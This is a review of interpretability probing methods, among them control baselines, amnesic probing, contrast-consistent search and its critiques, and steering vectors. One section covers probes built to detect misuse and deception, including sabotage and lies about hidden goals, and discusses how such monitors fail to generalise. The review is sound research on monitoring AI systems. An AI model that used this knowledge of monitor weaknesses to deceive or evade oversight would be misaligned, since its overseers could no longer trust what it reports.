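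Conneau and colleagues took the untrained encoder's good score as a sign that its architecture suits sentences. That may well be right, but it also means that the 89.5% score is almost no evidence of what the network learned from translation.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) found the same thing for single words a few months later. The best language model beat an untrained network by only 3 percentage points on parts of speech and 8 on a finer scheme of 1,327 grammatical tags. When the probes had only 1% of the training data, the untrained network scored below all the trained ones, and even below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag.

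They suggested that the activations of an untrained network still contain information about which words are nearby, and that a probe with enough data can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name the neighbouring words. Probes on the untrained network did better than probes on any trained one.

Earlier work in reservoir computing made the result less surprising. Engineers leave a random network untrained and train only a classifier on top of it, and they had used this method for tasks such as speech recognition. So in 2018 a reader of a probing paper had good reason to ask for the untrained network's score, which required training only a second probe.

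Control tasks complement the untrained-network baseline because they can distinguish networks on which probes are almost equally accurate. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. Individual words were harder to recognise in ELMo's second layer, so the probe had to rely more on something ELMo had learned.

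### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

These comparisons worked best when researchers shrank the probe or its training data, but nobody had a principled rule for how much to shrink them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

In one version, Alice has the activations and the n labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels without compression, which costs log₂K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

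L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

where the sum runs over the labels after the first block, and p is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label. A label with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs 3. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later blocks are cheap. A probe that has to memorise a table word by word keeps making expensive mistakes.

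At ELMo's lowest layer, which doesn't use context, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Code length was longer for the random tags, as it should be, at 302 kilobits compared with 173 for the real ones. One layer up, the accuracies look fairly close, at 91.9% for random tags and 97.5% for real ones, but the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Voita and Titov repeated the lowest-layer comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but code length wasn't shorter for the random tags in any.

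Code length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. On parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% for a trained ELMo layer and 95.7% for a randomised one that kept the trained word vectors, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The one exception among the seven tasks was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where another way of computing the code gave the randomised network a slightly shorter one at the second layer. Code length is a good measure of how easily a probe can extract a property, but it can't show whether the network uses that property.

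### Information that goes unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe on one of these networks still distinguished past from present tense in other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The results for singular and plural nouns were similar.

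Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues began with random word vectors instead, the tense scores fell to between 61% and 64% and were again about equal for both kinds of training data.

They then built an artificial task in which a network compares the first letters of two strings made of a's and b's. They inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" didn't affect the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information. Testing whether a network uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention.

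Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, supplied one. They deleted a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. If w is the direction a linear probe has found, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (w·h)w

removes everything along that direction. They trained a new probe on h′, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

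BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly when it could see them in its input. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information reduced this to 12.3%, while removing random directions reduced it to 56.5%. A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase 85.1% of the time, against 59.3% for guessing, but removing that information slightly improved word prediction.

In the phrase result, the information is readable but the model clearly doesn't use it at that point, though an earlier layer may already have used it. The result is less clear-cut when BERT has to predict hidden words, as it does in training. Deleting information about where phrases start and end then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, a little more than deleting random directions did. Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to the model, but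 they tested only six properties, too few to say much about the correlation in general.

Amnesic probing later needed correction too. To delete the fine-grained tags, the procedure had removed 585 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. The original method failed its control for two of them, because removing random directions did more damage than removing the property.

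Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried a more precise deletion, which averages the activations for each tag and removes only the directions that separate those averages. Removing the 45 such directions for fine-grained tags cut word prediction accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller than the original fall to 12.3% suggested. They could not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. They counted 125 citations of the old deletion method since 2024 in papers that mention neither of the two more precise alternatives they tested.

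### Film reviews in a randomised BERT

The untrained baseline is still useful for newer models and for properties less tied to grammar. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film reviews through a BERT with entirely random weights and averaged the activations over each review. At every layer, they reduced the activations to their main dimensions of variation and tested whether each one correlated with the review being positive. At p < 0.05, without correcting for the number of tests, some dimensions passed by chance, as some voxels did in the dead salmon's brain scan. The researchers do not expect these correlations to survive such a correction.

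A probe on the same random network did better than guessing, probably because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so a review's average vector still depends on whether it contains "awful" or "wonderful".

They therefore propose to test a probe against random networks instead of against guessing. The researcher gives B copies of the network new random weights, trains a probe on each and calculates

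p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 of the copies match the real network, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, so the probe's result does not clearly depend on training.

Méloux and colleagues ran this test on a trained BERT with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers had a larger lead over the random copies, so a larger sample might change this result. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. The other layers may still contain plenty of grammatical information, since much of it is in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers.

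A third experiment, with a more positive result, used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and adding random layers on top reduced it to about 0.38. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, partly because the random copies barely differ from one another. The gain over the word vectors was slight. Training had added something, but a comparison with guessing would have exaggerated how much.

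### Detectors for misuse and deception

The controls have become routine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning lead to the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

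Many probes are now used for purposes where mechanism matters less. A company that wants to catch misuse needs an accurate classifier that takes little compute, and a probe adds little because the model computes its activations anyway. The company doesn't need to know whether the model uses the information, or how much of the computation happens in the probe itself. Ravichander and colleagues allowed for something like this in 2020, when they wrote that probes can show what information is available to a later system.

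Google DeepMind has deployed such probes in Gemini to catch misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs performed poorly when the input changed from short texts to long ones, so the researchers had to develop new designs to handle that change. Pairing the probes with a language model prompted to judge the same input gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

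Deception is a harder target. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones written by open models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. The team then removed each successful direction and looked for another, as in amnesic probing, and found 20 directions in one model and nearly 100 in others. Having many directions is not a problem for a detector, but it is hard to argue that any one of them is the model's representation of deception.

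High accuracy on one dataset has also been a poor predictor of accuracy on others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that deception probes pick up spurious correlations and raise false alarms on honest answers, even in simple scenarios. The best universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032. Picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. Tests on synthetic data suggest that the larger gain is possible if the type is known in advance, which it often won't be when the model itself is suspected of deception. The wording of the instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, so a probe's score may depend mainly on that wording.

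Two later papers report progress on generalisation. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) had models adopt harmless and harmful personas and kept only the main directions in which the activations differed. Probes restricted to those directions generalised to new deception and sycophancy datasets better than probes on the raw activations. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, using more flexible probes and what it describes as the most diverse dataset of falsehoods so far. Its probes detected sabotage in long transcripts and lies about a hidden goal, both of which differ a lot from the training data. Hewitt and Liang's results are a reason to distrust flexible probes as evidence about a network, but the extra flexibility is acceptable in a detector that keeps working on new kinds of deception.

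## Finding truth by consistency, and the rival explanations

A probe for truth normally learns from statements that people have labelled true or false. This is a poor way to find out what a model knows, because people can only label what they know themselves, and the probe may learn to predict what people believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe that trains without labels. It looks for a direction in activation space that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely. They reasoned that truth has this property and that few other features of a language model are likely to share it.

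CCS interested many AI safety researchers. Within about a year, critics showed that simpler methods did nearly as well and that CCS sometimes found features unrelated to truth.

### From a question to a verdict

The researcher starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One text in each of these contrast pairs is true, but nobody has to label which one. The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the last token, h₁ for the "Yes" text and h₀ for the "No" text.

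The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average of the "Yes" activations from each h₁, and the average of the "No" activations from each h₀. They hoped the main remaining difference within a pair would be that one text is true and the other false.

A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true:

p₁ = σ(θ·h₁ + b) and p₀ = σ(θ·h₀ + b),

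where σ is an increasing function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the direction θ and the number b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

L = (p₁ + p₀ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₀)².

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0. A pair with 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and a pair with 0.9 and 0.9 has a loss of 1.45.

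To answer a question, the researcher averages p₁ and 1 − p₀ and checks whether the result is above 0.5, which is equivalent to checking whether p₁ is larger than p₀. Since b is the same for both texts, the answer depends only on whether θ·(h₁ − h₀) is positive. Training therefore affects the answers only through the direction of θ.

A probe that labels every true statement false can have the same loss as one that gets everything right, so the loss doesn't show which of the probe's two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and kept the more accurate one. This takes one bit of information from the test labels, so the evaluation was not entirely unsupervised. They also described a way to identify the false group without labels, but did not use it in the experiments. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the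 claim that both are true must also be false, and the group the probe puts that claim in is the false one.

### What the first results showed

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which ranged from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They compared it with simply asking the model (zero-shot) and with a "calibrated" version of zero-shot that shifts the threshold so that half of the answers fall on each side. A probe trained with labels served as a ceiling. The table also includes two simpler unsupervised methods from the same paper, which became important later. It omits T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

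| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| Top principal component of the differences | 69.2 | 4.7 |
| Clustering of the differences | 69.8 | 4.3 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS beat the calibrated model's own answers by 4 percentage points, closing about a quarter of the gap to the labelled probe. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, complained the same month that the headline gain was too small.

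The more exciting result came when Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. If this held more generally, CCS might detect when a model outputs something that its internal activations represent as false, even on questions that no human can answer.

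The experiment was weaker evidence than it looked. The absurd answers hardly affected most of the other models, so those models offered little test of CCS's robustness. Burns and colleagues also noted that correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, which suggests that the unfamiliar format may have affected the model more than the falsehoods did. And CCS kept its accuracy only with activations from the half of the network that processes the input text. With activations from the half that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

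Two other results show more clearly that CCS recovers useful information from the activations. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so it had not merely learned something about reviews. In another test, the researchers put the label in the middle of the text, so that the model's output at the last token should reveal little about it. CCS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for a method based on the outputs. Researchers still dispute whether the information CCS recovers is what the model itself takes to be true, and whether the consistency idea contributes much to finding it.

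Some groups built on CCS before anyone had settled this question. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes one such project, intended to draw out a model's knowledge directly.

### A constant, a random probe and twenty directions

The loss can be checked with a pencil. A probe that ignores the text and always gives the same probability p has a loss of

(2p − 1)² + p².

The derivative is 10p − 4, so the best constant is 0.4, and its loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. A trained probe with a loss above 0.2 therefore does worse than this constant on the measure that is supposed to identify truth.

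Fabien Roger reran CCS on the models UnifiedQA and GPT-J in 2023. He found that the probes sometimes overfitted their training data and, on new questions, often gave both texts in a pair a high probability, or both a low one. Their answers were still mostly right, because a correct answer only requires p₁ and p₀ to be in the right order. But such probabilities are hard to interpret as degrees of belief.

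Roger also tested untrained probes with random directions. They scored far above 50%, although CCS and labelled probes did better. Part of the excess arises because the researcher chooses each probe's sign on the test set, keeping whichever of the two readings scores higher. If a probe guesses at random on 100 questions, the number it gets right differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so the better reading has an expected score of about 54%. Most of the original test sets had 400 questions, which lowers the expected score to about 52%. That is too little to explain Roger's results, so most of the excess must come from the data.

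A simple model shows how. Suppose each difference h₁ − h₀ consists of a shift along one "truth" direction, forwards or backwards depending on the answer, plus noise that is equally large in every direction. If the shift accounts for a share r of the total variance, a random direction in a high-dimensional space will have an expected accuracy of

1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(r / (1 − r)),

after the researcher has picked the better sign. This is 60% if truth accounts for a tenth of the variance and 75% if it accounts for half. Without the choice of sign the average would be exactly 50%, since a random direction is as likely to point towards "false" as towards "true". But the choice of sign pays off this much only because the contrast pairs have already made the answer prominent. So a score of 75% may say more about the pairs than about the method that found the direction, and comparing CCS with guessing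 overstates what its training adds.

Roger also tested whether the direction is unique. As in amnesic probing, he removed each direction CCS found and ran CCS again, until he had 20 directions, all at right angles to one another. Accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, it dropped from 92% to 91% on the first repetition.

The model could have a single concept of truth and still produce this result. If truth shifts the activations along one direction and the noise is small, any direction that overlaps a little with the shift will separate true from false. For 20 directions at right angles to one another, the squared overlaps can sum to at most 1, so a typical overlap is at most about 0.22, which may be enough. Roger found that removing the single direction between the average true and average false activations reduced both CCS and labelled probes to guessing. Commenters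 replied that this may mostly reflect linear algebra rather than language models. Still, the 20 directions show that high accuracy on ordinary questions cannot identify one direction as the model's belief. Directions that agree on those questions may disagree on harder ones, where people would most want an answer.

Some of Roger's results favoured CCS. One probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each. Different training runs on the same data also produced fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.4, while two random directions in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about ±0.03. Burns agreed with most of the findings and mainly questioned how Roger interpreted some of them.

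### The contrast pairs do most of the work

In May 2023 Scott Emmons drew attention to the two simpler methods in the original paper. Both use the same contrast pairs and normalisation as CCS, and then use only the differences h₁ − h₀. One uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences vary most, and the answer depends on which side of zero a difference falls along it. The other searches for a direction along which the differences form two clusters. Their accuracies were 69.2% and 69.8%, which are 97% and 98% of CCS's 71.2%. An appendix table in the current version of the paper gives slightly higher accuracies for the two methods, 70.1% and 70.2%.

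CCS did beat PCA on four of the five models in the average, by nearly 5 points on one of them, and its results varied less between prompts. But the consistency loss, the part of the paper that attracted the most attention, contributed only a point or two. A close reader of the original tables could have seen this in December 2022.

PCA doesn't entirely dispense with consistency either. Write u = θ·h₁ and v = θ·h₀ for the scores of the two texts along a direction θ. Both average 0 after normalisation, so the variance of their difference is

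Var(u − v) = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv].

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last one adds to the total when u and v have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Emmons credits this decomposition to Nora Belrose. The same quantity can also be written as

2E[u²] + 2E[v²] − E[(u + v)²],

where the last term penalises inconsistency in much the same way as (p₁ + p₀ − 1)² does in CCS.

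The similar scores have two possible explanations. The consistency idea may be unnecessary, since PCA, a standard method that doesn't use it, does nearly as well. Or contrast pairs may already build the idea in, so that any sensible method using the differences benefits. In either case, the special loss explains little of the performance. PCA also has the practical advantage that its result can be calculated exactly and doesn't depend on a random start, because the best direction is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the differences. A researcher who wants to give consistency more weight can instead maximise E[(u − v)²] relative to E[(u + v)²], which is still an eigenvector problem.

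### Any yes-or-no property satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that neither CCS nor PCA can be relied on to find a model's knowledge. If both methods did find it, a similar score for PCA would matter little. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had hoped to use CCS to detect deception by comparing what a model knows with what it says.

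They began with two theorems. The first is that a probe can get a perfect score on the CCS loss with any division of the questions into two groups. To prove it, take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let the probe give p₁ = h and p₀ = 1 − h. The probabilities sum to one, and the smaller of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible. In this example, the probe answers "Yes" exactly when the number of letters is even.

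Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem starts from an arbitrary probe. Wherever its answer differs from the one h would give, replace p₁ and p₀ with 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₀. If the old values were 0.9 and 0.2, the new ones are 0.1 and 0.8. The answer flips, but the distance of the sum from 1 is still 0.1. The confidence term needs a small correction, because the original version only rewards probabilities near 0 and would change from 0.04 to 0.01 in this example. Farquhar and colleagues use

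min(p₁, p₀, 1 − p₁, 1 − p₀)²,

which is 0.01 both before and after. With this version, every probe has a counterpart with exactly the same loss for any other set of answers.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent all of these alternatives, or that training would find them. But consistency alone can still leave an enormous number of candidates for a linear probe. In a simplified case, which real networks are unlikely to match, a network stores each of d facts in its own dimension, with +1 if a text asserts the fact and −1 if the text denies it. Any direction made up of +1s and −1s then gives every statement and its negation opposite scores of the same size. There are 2^d such directions, and only one of them gives all the true statements a positive score.

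So if CCS finds truth, it must be because truth happens to be prominent in the activations or because the training procedure happens to favour it. That could well be true for some models and prompts, but this needs experimental evidence.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore added prominent but irrelevant features to the data and checked whether the methods found those instead. The main experiments used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and a set of positive and negative film reviews. They ran each method from 50 random starts and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

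In the first distractor test, half of the contrast pairs, chosen at random, had the word "Banana" added to the end of both texts, and the other half had "Shed". The unsupervised methods identified sentiment with high accuracy on the original reviews, but their accuracy was 50% on the altered ones. PCA and another clustering method had learned to distinguish the added words instead. CCS gave mixed results, but in many runs it separated the two words with 100% accuracy. Plots of the activations still showed the sentiment, but less prominently than the added word.

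Real datasets are unlikely to contain such a word, so the next test was somewhat more natural. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and gave a random opinion as hers, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

The effect was not universal. When the task was to classify short texts by topic, PCA and clustering still found the right answer on Chinchilla despite the bananas, and CCS did in some runs. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had been trained to follow instructions, was more resistant to the bananas, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the methods picked it up. This exception matters because most models now in use have had some such training. Farquhar and colleagues found that enough repetition produced the same pattern, so the training may have made the problem harder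 to trigger without removing it.

In a subtler version, the examples in the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but the prompt never stated her opinion on the text in question. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answers for companies and correct answers for other topics. This is more worrying than the banana result, because a model may represent many people's views, and a probe that tracked one person's views could look accurate until that person was wrong. But PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no effect.

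The last test used three reasonable prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and added no distractor. On Chinchilla, the methods did worst with the plainest prompt. They improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally, whether or not it presented the instruction as given to a fictional professor. People without labels would not know which prompt to trust. The differences between prompts were less systematic on the other two models.

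Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict. If two methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. Higher agreement suggests they find similar directions. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, since any two methods tend to fail on the same hard questions, but it is consistent with the small difference in their accuracy.

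In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also described a failed experiment. They had built a set of statements that implied a political stance with certain mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would discover those beliefs. The resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy, perhaps because of a bug or because the model was too weak. So they had good evidence that CCS can pick up an opinion described in the prompt, but not that it picks up views a model infers for itself. They still put more than 95% probability on CCS being unlikely to help alignment directly.

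### How a banana gets into the differences

The banana result puzzled one commenter on the post. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a direction for "banana" would give them the same score. The scores would cancel in h₁ − h₀, so the probe could not use them. A probe that used this direction would also have a high loss, because it would classify both texts as true or both as false.

One of the paper's authors answered that the probe had learned a combination of two features, the added word and the label. It is an exclusive or (XOR), which depends on whether two things match:

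| Added word | Label in the text | Value of the combined feature |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | +1 |
| Banana | negative | −1 |
| Shed | positive | −1 |
| Shed | negative | +1 |

The difference between the "positive" and "negative" texts is +2 for a banana review and −2 for a shed review, so its sign identifies the word. Normalisation doesn't remove the combined feature, because half of the "positive" texts have +1 and the other half −1, which already average to 0. The probe from the first theorem reads this combined feature.

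Truth has the same structure in this task. If "Banana" and "Shed" in the table are replaced with favourable and unfavourable reviews, the combined feature is +1 whenever the label is correct. A stronger normalisation that removed all such combinations would therefore also remove truth. Farquhar and colleagues mention a similar alternative explanation for the Alice result in a footnote. The probe may track only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the label, rather than the opinion itself.

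The commenter found this hard to believe, since it requires the model to represent the combination along a separate direction for no obvious reason, and tried to disprove it by training linear probes on a layer of LLaMA-2-13B. The texts were statements about the locations of cities, each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:", and some contained "not". A probe could detect the combination of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly, even though it has no obvious use to the model. The same happened with the combination of true/false and banana/shed. When the commenter shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect the individual words, but their accuracy on the combination was no better than the 75% that follows from detecting the words. This suggested that the model had learned the combination in training, which made the DeepMind account of the banana result much more plausible.

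This also raises a problem for probes trained with labels. Let a be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let b be +1 for statements that begin with "Alice" and −1 for the rest. Their product ab is then the combined feature. If every training example begins with "Alice", a and ab are identical in the training data, and a probe might give them equal weight:

a + ab = a(1 + b).

This is 2a for Alice's statements but 0 for everyone else's, so the probe would fail completely on them. In the LLaMA experiment, however, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked fine on Bob's. This is probably because the combined features vary less in the activations than the simple ones, so the probe relies on them less. Probes transferred less well, though, from statements without "not" to statements with it.

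### The warning from 2021

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raised the deeper objection to CCS before CCS was published. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, they asked how to get an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check the answers. They imagined training a "reporter" to answer questions about an AI's predictions. A good reporter would translate what the AI knows, while a bad one would work out what a human would believe and say that. Both would give the same answers wherever humans can tell what is true.

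One remedy they considered was to check the answers for consistency. They warned that a bad reporter would then only need to "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply", and suspected that there would always be a way to do so. They argued that if consistency were enough to determine the truth, people would not need other principles, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories. They called this argument far from watertight and thought that some check might still make honest reporting the easier strategy.

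Burns and colleagues cite this work, and describe their own approach as an empirical one that might work on current models even if it fails in the worst case. In a post that accompanied the paper, Burns discussed the problem that a future model might represent both what is true and what a human would say, and CCS might find the wrong one. Burns hoped that there would be only a few such candidates and that researchers could list them all and tell them apart. For instance, on questions too hard for any human, "what a human would say" should be near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident. A reader objected that humans can be confidently wrong, especially if something has deceived them.

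So a reader in December 2022 had good reason to doubt that CCS would separate a superhuman model's beliefs from those of humans, and could have predicted from the paper's own tables that PCA would nearly match it. It was harder to foresee that the first failures would involve a random word, such as "banana", at the end of a film review, because the 2021 argument concerned a sophisticated reporter that imitates people. The general point that many things other than truth are consistent did cover this case, but nobody published the two-line proof and the test until a year later.

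Another commenter on the DeepMind post argued that CCS had nothing to find in these experiments, because a model like Chinchilla, trained only to imitate human text, has no secret knowledge of its own, only simulations of what various people would write. On this view, the failures provide little evidence about later models trained to act as one consistent assistant. Farquhar and colleagues would expect those models to represent other people's beliefs too. They said they would change their minds if someone showed that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the beliefs it simulates, or found an objective way to tell whether a probe had recovered the model's own knowledge.

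### What became of the idea

An editor of the forum that hosted the DeepMind post wrote that dozens of people had wanted to start research in this direction. Some of them kept the contrast pairs, which had worked, and built better tests. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still found the right answer. This supports the original hope that a model's activations can reveal an answer that its output does not. But the best-performing probes were trained on labelled contrast pairs, so the result is stronger evidence for using contrast pairs than for searching without labels.

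*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) continues with CCS and adds new measures of the robustness of the knowledge a probe finds. It trains its standard probes with the same two-part loss, and says their output "can be interpreted as the model's internal estimate of the truth". The theorems from 2023 are a reason not to assume this. Robustness measures may help expose a probe that tracks the wording, but a probe that tracks Alice's opinions could be just as robust as one that tracks the truth.

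Burns returned to the problem when he co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which applies consistency to labels instead of activations. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives random labels to a few examples, then adds labels one at a time, searching for a set that scores well on mutual coherence, with a penalty for logical contradictions. Trying every possible set is infeasible for more than about a thousand examples, so the algorithm borrows from simulated annealing, in which a search sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck. Maximising the score still left many contradictions, so a separate step examines contradictory pairs and picks the best consistent labels for them.

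The results were much stronger than those of CCS. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues report that training on these labels was competitive with training on human ones for recognising common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems and judging how helpful an answer is. A chat assistant they trained with the method from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model also outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision.

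This is good evidence that coherence can replace human labels on tasks that people can already judge. It is weaker evidence about questions that nobody can check, because labels that follow a popular misconception or one person's opinions may also be coherent. The distractor test needs little change to work on this method. Before building on the method, someone could add a random opinion from Alice to every example and check whether the resulting labels match her opinions.

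## Steering vectors and the spread of effects across prompts

Amnesic probing deletes a direction to test whether a network uses it. In steering, the researcher instead adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. If adding a "refusal" vector makes a chatbot refuse harmless requests, that vector clearly affects refusal. Steering also appealed to people who wanted an easy way to control models, since it needs no training and doesn't change the weights.

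The early demonstrations were striking, but most of their published numbers were averages across prompts. Researchers later looked at individual prompts and found that the same vector could push the model towards a behaviour on most of them and away from it on many others.

### Building and adding a vector

Suppose a researcher wants a chatbot to be more willing to accept changes to itself, a trait known as corrigibility. The researcher collects questions with two possible answers, for example whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question gives a contrast pair whose texts differ only in the answer letter at the end. The researcher runs the model on both and records the activations at one layer at the position of that letter, h₊ for the corrigible answer and h₋ for the other. The steering vector is the average difference over all N questions:

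v = (1/N) Σ (h₊ − h₋).

Both texts contain the same question, so most of what the activations encode about its topic cancels out. The corrigible answer has to be A in some questions and B in others, because otherwise v would partly encode the letter.

To steer the model on a new prompt, the researcher replaces the activations h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + a·v

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the model away from the behaviour.

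No formula gives the right layer or strength, so researchers usually try every layer and keep the one with the largest effect, which tends to be near the middle of the network. The vector must be strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that it ruins the text. Strengths are also hard to compare between studies because the vectors differ in length. One early vector for anger worked well at a strength of 10, where it was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. Its inventors roughly estimated that about 90% of the result then came from the vector and the rest from the prompt.

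### Weddings and system prompts

That vector comes from *Activation Addition* (2023), in which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues built each vector from a single pair of short prompts and tested it on GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given "I hate you because", the model normally continued with an insult. After they added the activations for "Love" and subtracted those for "Hate", it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a wedding vector added at the best layer, the model mentioned weddings in over 90% of 200 completions of one prompt, compared with about 2% without the vector.

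As a control, Turner and colleagues also added a random vector of the same length as the anger vector. It changed the model's next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did, but didn't make the text angrier. In another control, they put the word "weddings" in front of a text instead of adding the wedding vector. The word made the model about 13% worse at predicting text unrelated to weddings (measured by perplexity), while the vector hardly affected those predictions. The wedding vector also made a negligible difference to the model's answers on almost 30,000 factual sentences.

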